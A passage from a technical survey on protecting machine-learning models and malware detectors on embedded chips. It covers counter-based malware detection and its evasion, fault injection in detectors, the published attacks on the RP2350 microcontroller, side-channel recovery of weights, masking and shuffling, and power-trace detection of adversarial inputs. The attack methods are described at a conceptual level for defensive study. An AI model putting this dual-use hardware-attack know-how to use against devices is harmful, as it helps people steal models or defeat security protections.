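| J48 (single tree) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| OneR (rule on one counter) | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.3% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| SGD (linear) | 80.0% | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

The J48 tree loses 2.7 percentage points of accuracy when the number of counters falls from 16 to four, and boosting recovers 1.8 of them. It loses another 5.9 points when the number falls from four to two, and an ensemble recovers only 1.3 of those. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues therefore recommend at least four counters. Their four count data cache loads, data cache stores, executed branches and mispredicted branches. A microcontroller without a cache or branch predictor could count loads, stores and branches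 but would need a substitute for mispredicted branches.

With 16 counters, the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, was less accurate than OneR, which applies a simple rule to a single counter. But it gave a random malicious sample a higher score than a random harmless one 96% of the time, so a better alarm threshold would probably have made it considerably more accurate.

### Area, power and time

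Patel and colleagues turned 11 classifiers into circuits for a large Virtex-7 FPGA running at 100 MHz. Each classifier takes eight event counts as input. The last column gives the energy per classification, which is power multiplied by the time one classification takes. Area is the sum of lookup tables, flip-flops and multiplier blocks.

| Classifier | Clock cycles per verdict | Estimated power | Area | Energy per verdict |
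|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneR | 1 | 0.324 W | 1,258 | 3 nJ |
| J48 | 9 | 0.436 W | 1,801 | 39 nJ |
| SGD | 34 | 0.444 W | 2,556 | 151 nJ |
| Logistic regression | 68 | 0.630 W | 13,041 | 428 nJ |
| Multilayer perceptron | 302 | 1.030 W | 36,252 | 3.1 µJ |

The tree is one-twentieth the size of the neural network and uses about one-eightieth of the energy per classification. The power column is less useful to the designer of a battery-powered device, because most of the power must be what the large FPGA draws whatever circuit it holds. The tree draws 0.436 W, fifty times as much as the whole heartbeat monitor on the small Lattice FPGA, but even OneR, which does almost no computation, draws 0.324 W. The figures also leave out the logic that fetches the counts.

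*Silent Blindness*, by Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), cites a companion study that laid out the 144 detectors in silicon. In that study, detectors using four counters performed nearly as well as those using sixteen and took up about half the area. An ensemble of ten classifiers took up ten times the area of a single classifier and improved detection by one to six points.

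Running a classifier in software needs no extra chip area but takes processor time. When Patel and colleagues ran theirs in the Linux kernel at 800 MHz, each classification took between 0.62 and 0.87 ms. The decision tree took 0.66 ms, or about 530,000 clock cycles. Running it every 10 ms would use about 7% of a core at that speed, but more than half of a 100 MHz microcontroller's time. However, the simpler OneR classifier took as long as the tree, so nearly all of this time must be overhead from Linux and from reading the counters. Without an operating system, a tree should need only microseconds.

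### Do the counts reveal malice?

Demme and colleagues argued in 2013 that processor event counts can be used to detect malware even after an attacker rewrites its code. A program that steals location data, for example, still has to switch on the GPS receiver, decode the signal and send out the result, and these stages should leave a recognisable pattern in the counts. The researchers collected 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs for Android and Linux. Where an Android malware family had several variants, they trained detectors on a third of them and tested on the rest. For some mobile malware, they reached nearly 90% accuracy with 3% false positives.

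Detection rates varied a lot between malware families. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the detector flagged 96.6% of the threads of AnserverBot, a family with 187 variants, but only 25% of those of DogWars. It flagged every thread in seven families, but six of these had a single variant, so the researchers had trained and tested on separate runs of the same malware. One Android system program accounted for most of the harmless threads in the test, and the results were worse without it.

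In "Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?", Zhou and colleagues conclude that the claim is a myth. They see no reason why malicious intent should show up in low-level processor events. Ransomware and a legitimate privacy tool, for example, both encrypt files, but they differ in who holds the key, which the counters don't record.

They also criticised how earlier researchers had split their data. They ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious Windows programs 32 times each, then compared splitting the recordings at random with splitting them by program. A random split puts runs of the same program in both the training and the test data, so the classifier only has to recognise programs it already knows, which a list of file fingerprints could do perfectly. Splitting by program keeps all of a program's runs together, which tests whether the classifier can judge unfamiliar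 programs.

Across 1,000 repeated cross-validations, the best classifier, a random forest, averaged an F1 score of 81.3%. More than 20% of the programs the detectors flagged were harmless. Zhou and colleagues estimate that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation. They also added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++, and every classifier missed the modified program, even after training on Notepad++ and the ransomware separately.

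Other groups that kept test programs out of the training data got similar results. Patel and colleagues split 109 programs this way, and most of their classifiers reached 80 to 90% accuracy. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, tested two classifiers on 100 new programs and measured about 76%. These figures are well below the 96 to 98% that the best tree-based detectors reached in the 144-detector comparison. The paper on that comparison describes dividing samples but doesn't mention keeping all samples from a program on one side of the split, so some of the difference may come from detectors recognising programs they were trained on.

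If a detector has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, and one program in a thousand is malicious, only about one alarm in 250 would be true. Such a detector is too unreliable to shut down a device on its own.

KAUST's *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022) defends the method by citing its use in protecting power grids and in Intel's Threat Detection Technology, which Microsoft uses in its Defender for Endpoint security product. According to Jafri and colleagues, Intel's system looks for ransomware and hidden cryptocurrency mining, and runs its model on the graphics processor to reduce the load on the main cores.

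The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cryptocurrency mining and bulk encryption repeat the same heavy computation for a long time, so their event counts are easier to recognise than those of malware in general. A security product can also check a suspicious program by other means before acting. The case for relying on a general detector alone remains weak, and a microcontroller seldom has a second scanner. *A Cautionary Tale* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that many researchers have since avoided the shortcomings it criticised.

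### Malware that imitates normal counts

Even a detector that recognises today's malware may fail once attackers adapt to it. Kuruvila and colleagues reproduced an attack that first copies the detector. The attacker runs many programs past it, records the verdicts and trains a substitute model on them. The substitute then shows in which direction to change the counts. If x is the vector of counts and C is the model's error on the correct label, the attacker aims for

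x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓC)

where ∇ₓC gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and ε sets the size of the change. The attacker cannot write to the counters directly, so a second, harmless-looking piece of code runs on the same core to produce the extra events. Comparisons that always fail raise the number of mispredicted branches, and flushing an array from the cache and reading it again raises the number of cache misses.

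The attack lowered the decision tree's precision from 75.7% to 54.0% and the neural network's from 72.4% to 51.0%, close to guessing. The paper defines a false positive as malware labelled harmless, the reverse of the usual meaning. Its "precision" may therefore be recall, in which case the detectors missed almost half the malware after the attack.

Randomised detectors are designed to avoid giving the attacker a fixed target. An earlier design, RHMD, switches at random between several detectors, so an attacker who queries it gets inconsistent results. Islam and colleagues, whose work Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues summarise, calculated the best switching probabilities by treating detection as a game between defender and attacker. They also found that an attacker who knows the exact design can still evade all the detectors, but the effort needed grows in proportion to the number of detectors.

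Kuruvila and colleagues vary the set of counters as well as the classifier. Their defence restored 99.4% of the detector's original accuracy, which was about 76% in their reproduction. They put the chance of guessing the whole arrangement at 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴ for a processor with 20 countable events. That figure exaggerates the protection, because malware whose counts look normal on every event would pass whichever classifier was in use, without the attacker guessing the arrangement.

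This defence is hard to use on small devices. A core that can count only cycles and instructions has almost no sets of counters to switch between, and each extra classifier takes up memory or chip area. A check that compares fixed firmware's instruction count with an exact expected value may be harder to fool, because padding code adds instructions and moves the count further from that value.

### Faults inside the detector

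An attacker can also damage the detector instead of changing the malware. *Silent Blindness* examined the effects of a fault in one part of a detector's logic, whether from ageing, a manufacturing defect or deliberate fault injection. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues simulated 453,174 faults in 140 of the 144 detectors. Some faults held a comparator's output at one value, and others flipped one bit of a stored threshold or weight.

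The two-counter tree shows why the consequences differ so much. If the first comparator always outputs "below 2,000,000 stores", the six malicious windows above that threshold go on to the second test. The tree then misses any that don't also contain many mispredicted branches. If it misses all six, recall falls from eight out of eight to two out of eight. Flipping the highest bit of the 32-bit threshold has the same effect, because it raises the threshold above two billion, more stores than the processor could make in 10 ms. Flipping the lowest bit only changes the threshold to 2,000,001, which almost never matters.

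In the study, a fault counts as critical if it lowers recall by at least five percentage points, and silent if it changes both recall and the false-positive rate by less than 0.1 points. A four-counter J48 tree has 115 comparators and 3,910 possible faults. Of these, 3.9% are critical and 51.5% are silent, but the worst one cuts recall from 97.0% to 36.9%. Across all the tree-based detectors, 72.3% of faults are silent on average. The most damaging faults are near the top of the tree, which every sample passes through. A fault in the first comparator lowers recall by 19.5 points on average, while faults more than ten levels down have almost no effect.

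Linear detectors have far fewer possible faults, but each is more dangerous. The four-counter SGD detector has 25 possible faults, of which 28% are critical. A single flipped bit can reduce its recall to zero. Another 44% of the faults raise the false-positive rate by at least five percentage points, which could lead the operator to switch the detector off.

Silent faults are hard to find from outside. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 labeled events, which a device in the field does not have. A single silent fault does little harm because, by definition, it barely changes the error rates, although it may hide a larger loss on one type of malware. The study did not test the combined effect of several faults.

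Using fewer counters saves area but makes some detectors more vulnerable to faults. The share of critical faults in the SGD detector rises from 18.8% with 16 counters to 46.7% with two. Ensembles reduce this vulnerability, though they add little accuracy for their size. With bagging, none of the faults tested in the 17 four-counter ensembles was critical, because one wrong vote in ten rarely changes the majority. AdaBoost protects less well because a fault in a heavily weighted member can still decide the outcome.

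Designers can save area by protecting only the comparators whose faults cause the largest losses. The designer simulates every fault, records the worst loss each comparator can cause, and protects those whose worst loss exceeds a chosen limit. Protection means building three copies that vote, at about 2.3 times the area of the original. For the J48 tree, protecting 16 of the 115 comparators would lower the worst predicted loss from 60.1 to 3.3 points, for about 35% more area.

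Nobody has yet built the hardened detector. The prediction assumes that the protection corrects every fault, and it covers single faults in a model of the detector's structure, not in its actual gates. The recall figures come from all 7,400 samples, including those used for training, so they measure how much a fault changes the detector, not how well it would catch unseen malware.

Merely detecting a fault takes less area. The study puts duplicating a part and comparing the two outputs at about 1.15 times its area. A computer can fall back on software scanning when its detector is found to be broken. A sensor without a scanner would need another safe response, such as restarting or not running the model.

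## Detecting physical tampering with the chip

An attacker with physical access to the device can cause faults in a malware detector, but the checks that run at start-up are usually a better target. If a well-timed fault disrupts one of these checks, the attacker can run any software and read out the model. Many chips therefore contain tamper sensors, which detect the disturbance that causes a fault.

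He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*, distinguish two ways of causing a fault. One is to flip a stored bit directly, usually with a laser. The other, which is much cheaper, is to upset the circuit's timing. A register copies its input at every tick of the clock, and the input has to settle shortly before the tick:

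signal delay + settling time < clock period

At 150 MHz the clock ticks every 6.67 ns. Suppose a signal takes 5 ns to reach a register and must settle 0.2 ns before the next tick. If an attacker slows the circuit's gates by 30%, the signal takes 6.5 ns to arrive. With the settling time, the total is 6.7 ns, which is longer than the clock period, so the register copies a wrong value. A drop in supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or heat can slow the gates. An attacker can also cause the error by making the tick come early.

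### Sensors for voltage, clock, heat, light and probes

Supply-voltage sensors are the most common kind of tamper sensor. A brownout detector resets the chip when the supply falls below a threshold, which protects against weak batteries but is too coarse to catch many deliberate glitches. Glitch detectors respond to much shorter disturbances. Nordic Semiconductor tunes its detectors to trigger before the chip's logic fails, according to *Glitch detector*, a datasheet page for one of its wireless microcontrollers.

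Each glitch detector in Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller instead contains two one-bit memory cells that should always match, according to the security firm IOActive. A glitch may flip only one of them, which triggers the detector at once. If it flips both, a delay in the feedback to one cell makes them differ at the next clock cycle.

A clock monitor checks whether each tick comes on time. One built by He and colleagues measures the normal width of the clock pulse and compares every later pulse with it. If the difference exceeds a small allowance for natural variation, the monitor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. One monitor detects nine of the twelve basic ways to distort a clock signal, and a second, which covers the other half of each cycle, detects the remaining three. The monitor's delay circuit also slows down when the voltage drops or the chip heats up, so it detects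 attacks that cause either change.

Each monitor takes up 1,500 µm² in an older 65 nm manufacturing process, so more than 600 would fit in a square millimetre. It draws 0.2 mW with a 2 MHz clock and 1.12 mW at 1.25 GHz. Left on all day, it would use between 17 and 97 J, compared with 56 J for Yadav's scene classifier running once a minute. The monitor has little to protect while the clock is stopped, so a device that is awake 1% of the time could switch it off for the rest, so that it uses less than 1 J a day. Nordic Semiconductor tells designers to save power by switching off its glitch detectors when they are not in use.

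A temperature sensor triggers when the chip leaves its rated temperature range. Attackers can use heat to extract secrets, and He et al. cite an experiment that recovered secret RSA keys by heating the hardware. Temperature changes slowly compared with voltage, so occasional readings are usually enough, and the sensor can use very little energy.

Light sensors can detect tampering because a chip is dark inside its package. But a laser spot can be smaller than a single logic block, so the designer has to spread many sensors across the circuit. Three laser-detection designs cited by He and colleagues added 28%, 20% and as little as 3% to the circuit's area. The design that added the least area uses ordinary inverters, the simplest logic gates, as its sensors.

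A mesh is a layer of fine wires over the top of the chip. A circuit sends signals through the wires and raises an alarm if someone cuts or short-circuits one to reach the circuits below. The mesh takes up wiring space, can detect tampering only while it has power, and leaves the underside of the chip uncovered.

Basic sensors add little to a chip's price. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the cheapest RP2350 at $0.80 in bulk and its predecessor, the RP2040, at $0.70. The extra ten cents covers faster processors and more memory as well as the sensors.

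### Five ways past the RP2350's defences

The RP2350 went on sale in August 2024 with unusually strong protection for its price. Customers can permanently set it to start only signed software. It keeps its keys and security settings in one-time-programmable memory, whose bits can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Four glitch detectors reset the chip when they trigger. A redundancy coprocessor, a small circuit attached to the main processor, checks that critical code runs in the right order and that important values remain consistent. If a check fails, the coprocessor halts every core.

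Customers have to set up both defences in their own products. According to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), the detectors are off by default, and programmers have to add the coprocessor's instructions to their code. The built-in start-up program already uses these instructions extensively.

Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, it then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five.

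Aedan Cullen attacked the power supply of the one-time programmable memory, which has its own pin that the glitch detectors do not monitor. When the chip reads its security settings from this memory, it also reads a known value close to them, which should come out wrong if the power fails. But when the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the power just after the check, so the chip used the known value as its settings, and that value happened to re-enable debugging.

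Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the processor skip an instruction while handling a reboot command, so that it ran unsigned code. The code that carries out the command lacked the fault protection used in the code that accepts it. Muench and colleagues explain that the glitch detectors are calibrated for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, while the USB start-up code runs on a slower one. A slower clock probably makes the detectors less effective because it gives their internal signals more time to arrive.

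Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and aimed a laser at the back of the chip as it prepared to check a signature. The chip then checked a valid program and ran a different one. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses from a small coil to disturb two instructions that lock the memory. Both methods affect only a small area, and the four detectors are at fixed places elsewhere on the chip.

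IOActive read the memory directly with a focused ion beam, which makes programmed cells look different from blank ones. The method shows whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is set, but not which one. The chip is opened and isn't running during the examination, so its tamper detectors can't respond.

The equipment ranged from hobbyist tools to a rented laboratory. Most of the prices below come from Keysight's *Security Highlight*. The last column describes revision A4, which Raspberry Pi released in 2025.

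| Attack | Equipment | Revision A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the one-time memory | Well under $1,000 | Fixed by changing the circuit around the memory |
| Voltage glitch during reboot | Relatively inexpensive voltage-glitching tools | Fixed in the start-up program |
| Laser during the signature check | Home-built system, under €1,000 | Fixed in the start-up program |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Pulse generator and small coil | Fixed in the start-up program |
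| Ion-beam imaging | $400–600 an hour, for several days per chip | Not fixed |

A successful attack can become a cheap product. Keysight warns that someone could build the voltage attacks into a "modchip", an add-on circuit that typically costs less than $100 and injects the fault automatically. The buyer would need far less skill than the person who developed the attack.

### What the detectors did catch

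IOActive tested how well the detectors catch the faults they were designed for, which the contest did not show. It glitched the processor's main power supply while the processor ran a simple loop. At the two lowest of the four sensitivity settings, the detectors caught nothing. At the third, nearly 7% of the glitches in the most successful series disrupted the loop without triggering an alarm. At the highest setting, only about one in 625,000 did.

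Even at that rate, IOActive averaged one success in under six hours, making around 30 attempts a second. The test was much easier than a real attack, because the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction constantly and the researchers controlled the timing. IOActive estimates that a real attack might take months. The highest setting therefore provides useful protection against ordinary voltage glitches, and the lower ones provide little or none.

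Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how effective the detectors are and how difficult double faults and laser attacks are. It now advises against using the coprocessor's random delay before each check, which was meant to make faults harder to time but in practice can make them easier to time.

The ion-beam attack targets the memory cells, which revision A4 did not change. Raspberry Pi recommends storing the opposite of each secret bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every pair looks the same in the attacker's image. It also recommends a different key for each device, so that opening one chip doesn't expose the others.

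Researchers broke A4's protections after about a year. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how they recovered the contest secret from an A4 chip with its detectors set to maximum sensitivity. They located the register that controls debugging by the faint light its transistors emit, then used a laser to switch debugging back on. The attack required opening the chip, and the laboratory used about $250,000 of equipment. A later attacker might need less, because Courdesses had already built a laser system for less than €1,000 and someone who knows where to aim could skip the search.

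The RP2350 is not unusually weak, since IOActive considers it possibly one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market. The maker of the ESP32 V3, a cheap wireless chip, had redesigned it to resist faults, but Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) bypassed its signature check and memory encryption with a single electromagnetic pulse. Sensors in chips of this class can make an attack more expensive, but a model worth more than the attack equipment needs protection that doesn't depend on those sensors.

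### Resets, erased keys and deliberate alarms

A reset stops the current attempt, but the attacker can try again as soon as the chip restarts. The RP2350 and Nordic Semiconductor's chips record that a detector caused the reset, so software could count these events and respond more severely after a certain number. If the chip allowed only 100 attempts, an attacker with IOActive's success rate of one in 625,000 would have about a 1 in 6,250 chance of succeeding.

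The severe response is usually to erase the keys. Without them, a thief can't use the encrypted model in storage, but neither can the owner until somebody supplies new keys. Oesch and colleagues list automatic key erasure among the features of some FPGAs. Their warning that an attacker could set off an alarm on purpose also applies to key erasure.

Triggering an alarm is much easier than stealing a secret. To steal a secret, an attacker has to disturb one particular instruction without being detected, but any glitch that a sensor detects can trigger an alarm. More sensitive sensors therefore make secrets harder to steal but alarms easier to trigger, whether deliberately or by accident. A detector that checks every cycle of a 150 MHz clock makes 4.7 × 10¹⁵ checks a year, so limiting false alarms to one a year requires a false-positive rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per check.

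An attacker who can touch a heart monitor could remove its battery, so tamper response adds danger mainly when the attacker can trigger it from a distance or when its effects last after the attacker has left. Both are plausible, since He et al. cite an attack that used electromagnetic interference to cause faults in drones without touching them, and a device whose keys have been erased may have to go back to the manufacturer.

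The right response to tampering depends on what the device does. A security camera can erase its keys and wait for a technician. A heart monitor could erase the key to its model but keep running a simple heart-rate alarm, which needs no secret. Nordic's chips allow this choice because a detector can notify the software instead of resetting the chip. The RP2350's coprocessor halts everything, so it is a poor fit for a device that must keep working. Raspberry Pi, which makes the RP2350, excludes life support and other medical devices from its products' intended uses.

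### Why measurement sets off no alarm

An attacker who only measures the chip's power consumption leaves its voltage, clock and temperature within their normal ranges, so none of these sensors responds. The measurements can still reveal the weights. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 takes a little current, so power consumption depends on the numbers the chip is processing.

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret 8-bit weight, which has only 256 possible values. For each possible value, the attacker calculates the products for thousands of inputs and predicts how much power the chip should draw for each one. The correct value gives the predictions that best match the measured power. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

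*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) notes that models may be easier targets than encryption keys. A device can replace its key regularly, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect for any one key, but the model's weights stay the same. Side-channel attacks also need far fewer queries than copying a model from its outputs alone.

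Electromagnetic measurements work similarly and need only a probe near the chip. A sensor cited by He and colleagues can detect such a probe, because the probe changes the frequency of an on-chip circuit that contains a coil. But this sensor would not detect someone measuring the current in the supply wire. Defenders have to change the computation so that the measurements are less informative, even though they can also use power measurements themselves to check a device's behaviour.

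### Masking

To split a bit x into two random shares for masking, the chip picks a random bit x₁ and computes x₂ = x ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of x, so measuring only one share reveals nothing about x. The chip calculates with the shares and combines them only at the end.

The cost comes from operations that mix the shares of two values. Multiplying the bits a and b normally takes one AND gate, but with two shares each it takes four:

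(a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The chip also needs a fresh random bit to keep the partial results from revealing anything. Using n shares requires n² products, so *Double Strike* (2026) describes the overhead of masking as quadratic.

Dubey and colleagues masked a network that recognises handwritten digits on an FPGA. Its weights are only +1 or −1, so it mostly needs additions. Masking increased the area-delay product 4.7- to 5.4-fold, the range Oesch and colleagues cite. The lower figure comes from a faster masked adder, which takes 31 clock cycles instead of 100. The design withstood a basic power attack with millions of measurements, but a variant with half the area-delay product leaked detectably after 270,000 measurements.

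These figures date from 2021, but later designs do not clearly have lower overhead. *PermuteV* (2025) cites a fully masked FPGA design that takes only 3.5% longer per inference but needs 5.9 times the area, which makes its area-delay product about 6.1 times as large. With the same increase in area, the heartbeat network on the small Lattice FPGA would grow from 2,861 to about 16,900 lookup tables, roughly three times as many as the chip has. If power rises in proportion to area, the network's energy per inference would rise from 0.8 to about 5 mJ.

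Raspberry Pi uses masking for a smaller task, the AES encryption that protects the RP2350's stored software. It combines masking with a random order of operations and has offered another $20,000 for a practical attack by measurement. According to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off the random ordering to make the challenge easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. These defenses cover only the decryption of the software, so once a model is running, its calculations can leak the weights that were encrypted in storage.

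### Shuffling, and how its order leaks

Shuffling adds less overhead than masking. The chip computes the neurons of each layer, and the multiplications within each neuron, in a new random order every time. The same moment in two recordings then corresponds to different weights, so the attacker's measurements no longer line up. Shuffling can also strengthen masking against an attacker who combines measurements of both shares. When Dubey and colleagues added it to their masked design, the design withstood this attack for at least three million measurements.

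*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) recommends masking or shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 multiplications at once. In larger accelerators, the simultaneous calculations create noise that hides much of the information in power measurements, although measurements taken close to the chip may still separate the calculations. A microcontroller has few multipliers, so it gets little of this protection.

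The weak point of shuffling is how the device chooses the order. Programs commonly use the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list of neurons and swaps each one with another at a random position. The processor picks each position by dividing a random number by the number of neurons left and keeping the remainder. As *BlackJack* (2023) explains, this operation leaks through the side channel. An attacker who recovers the positions can reconstruct the order and realign the measurements.

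*BlackJack* moves the shuffling into hardware. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) keeps it in software but masks the remainder calculation, which was effective in tests on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Shuffling therefore also requires protecting the code that creates the randomness.

MACPruning also tries to avoid the overhead of masking. It randomly ignores some input pixels and skips the corresponding calculations, but *Double Strike* broke it. Software can instead run on a processor that randomises its own instructions, but this feature has to be designed into the chip. *PermuteV* cites one such processor that made programs 13.7 to 41.8% slower and the core 22.7% larger.

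### Protecting an accelerator that is already on sale

Owners of existing accelerators cannot add masked circuits, and Google's Edge TPU doesn't even support conditional branches. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They trained several versions of each layer's weights, penalizing versions that were too similar, and made sure any combination worked. The device picks a random combination for each inference.

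Because the chip cannot branch, it multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, it has to compute every version and discard all but one result. Inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and the models grew by 4% to 333%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Protecting just the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, increased inference time from 19.5 to 62 ms. At the Edge TPU's 2 W, that would raise the energy per image from about 39 to 124 mJ.

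Kurian and colleagues measured leakage by comparing recordings for one fixed input with recordings for random inputs. They calculated a t-score, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its statistical uncertainty. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. In a small digit classifier with two versions per layer, the second layer's peak score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152.

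A stronger setting, with eight very different versions, brought most of the second layer below 4.5 and lowered the first layer's peak to 42. This improvement is smaller than it looks, because the t-score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, and this test used 20,000 instead of the earlier test's 100,000. With 100,000 recordings, the same leaks would score √5 times as high, so the first layer's peak would be about 94 and the second layer's above 10.

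Adding versions also has diminishing returns. In the paper's formula, the useful variation grows with (V − 1)/V, where V is the number of versions. Going from two versions to eight raises that factor only from 0.5 to 0.875, and in the experiments the versions became more alike as more were added. An attacker who could tell from the recordings which version had run could sort them and attack each version separately. Others have already identified shuffle orders this way.

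## Detecting manipulated inputs and altered weights during inference

The power measurements that help a thief recover a model's weights can also help the device's owner detect an attack. They are useful against adversarial examples, which arrive through the camera or microphone like any other input and are processed by unmodified code. The device can use checksums and similar tests against attacks that leave the input alone and instead alter the weights or disturb the arithmetic.

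### How AdvScan works

A chip's power consumption depends on the numbers it processes, and an adversarial example should produce unusual ones. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a handwritten 0 so that a model labels it 6. The picture still looks mostly like a 0, so the neurons' outputs, called activations, probably differ from those for a genuine 6. The power trace, which records consumption over time, may then differ too.

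In *AdvScan* (2026), Paul and Zuzak turn this idea into a detector for customers who license a model as a sealed program and cannot inspect its weights. They put a 10 Ω resistor in the microcontroller's supply line and measure the voltage across it while the model computes its last layer, where adversarial examples stood out most. Before deployment, the owner prepares a baseline for each class:

1. Run about 100 harmless inputs of that class and record a trace for each.
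2. Pass the traces through a band-pass filter that keeps only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where all the traces have a peak.
3. Pick one filtered trace at random as the template.
4. Correlate the other traces with the template. A correlation of 1 means that two traces have the same shape, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

In use, AdvScan records one trace per input, filters it and correlates it with the template for the predicted class. A one-sample t-test converts the result into a p-value, which is meant to be the probability that a harmless input would deviate from the baseline at least this much. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.00001.

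Suppose that harmless 6s have an average correlation of 0.90 with their template and a standard deviation of 0.02. The altered 0 scores 0.80, five standard deviations below the average. Its p-value is about 0.000003, so AdvScan flags it. A genuine but untidy 6 that scores 0.85 has a p-value of about 0.01 and passes.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, one with an Arm Cortex-M4 core and the other with a Cortex-M33. They used three small models, which recognise handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands. The adversarial examples came from three families of attack: the fast gradient sign method, which is the single-step attack that Kuruvila and colleagues used against malware detectors; projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Among 318,400 inputs,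 AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples, 24 of them spoken commands, and raised no false alarms.

Earlier detectors used other signals. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) recorded electromagnetic emissions. Paul and Zuzak report that it had an accuracy of over 90% and a latency of 169 ms on an FPGA accelerator with a much larger power budget than a microcontroller. They also cite AdvHunter, which reads hardware performance counters and reached 98.74% accuracy. These systems ran different models on different hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

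### Time, memory and energy

On either microcontroller, inference takes 0.96 ms and checking the trace adds about 1.64 ms. If the device holds back each answer until the check finishes, it takes about 170% longer to respond. This percentage probably applies only to the smallest model. Paul and Zuzak give a single inference time, but the photograph classifier, ResNet-20, needs about 40 million multiplications, which would take a microcontroller far longer than a millisecond. The same check would add about 1% to the 153 ms that Yadav's scene classifier takes.

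Each trace takes 10 kB of RAM, which would fit in the 65 KB that Yadav's classifier left free. The templates also need permanent storage and would take about 100 kB for ten classes at full length.

A second chip can do the checking instead, but the trace has to reach it over a serial link. Paul and Zuzak calculate that the result arrives after 13 ms over SPI, 228 ms over I²C or 871 ms over UART. The device can release its answers immediately and accept a late warning, but a slow link also limits how many answers the second chip can check. At ten inferences a second, the UART link could carry only about one trace in nine.

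Paul and Zuzak report no energy measurements. The microcontroller that ran the speech model for Zhang and colleagues drew about 110 mW. At that power, 1.65 ms of processing would use 0.18 mJ. The resistor also wastes energy, dropping 0.3 V, or 9% of a 3.3 V supply, at a current of 30 mA. A fast external converter would also use power.

### What no false alarms can prove

By the "rule of three", a detector that raises no false alarms on N harmless inputs could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 3/N. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N.

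Paul and Zuzak give only the combined number of harmless and adversarial inputs, but their totals suggest how many were harmless. They used 50 attack settings. Suppose that they tested 100 harmless inputs per class, plus ten adversarial examples for each pair of true and false labels at each setting. Ten classes have 90 such pairs, and the standard version of the spoken-command task has 12 classes and therefore 132 pairs:

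10 × 100 + 90 × 10 × 50 = 46,000

12 × 100 + 132 × 10 × 50 = 67,200

Both totals equal those in the paper, so the three models together had 3,200 harmless inputs on each chip, or 6,400 in all. The other 312,000 inputs cannot be used to measure false alarms.

With N = 6,400, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.047%. A device that runs ten inferences a second makes 864,000 a day, so it could raise up to about 400 false alarms a day. For one chip alone, the upper limit is about 800. Even if AdvScan works as designed, its threshold of 0.00001 implies about nine false alarms a day. If an attacker submits one adversarial example a day, only about one alarm in ten would be true.

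The nine-a-day figure also assumes that harmless correlations follow a normal distribution, even for very rare values. Paul and Zuzak checked this with 100 values per class, which is too few to test the assumption for values expected once in 100,000.

The choice of harmless inputs may also have helped AdvScan avoid false alarms. ResNet-20 typically mislabels around one in ten unfamiliar photographs without any attack. If AdvScan detects a mismatch between the trace and the predicted label, it should flag many of these errors. The absence of false alarms suggests that the model labelled most of the harmless test inputs correctly. A camera in the field would also capture images that the model mislabels.

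### Gaps in the method

The t-test that Paul and Zuzak describe would not give the results they report. Their formula is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

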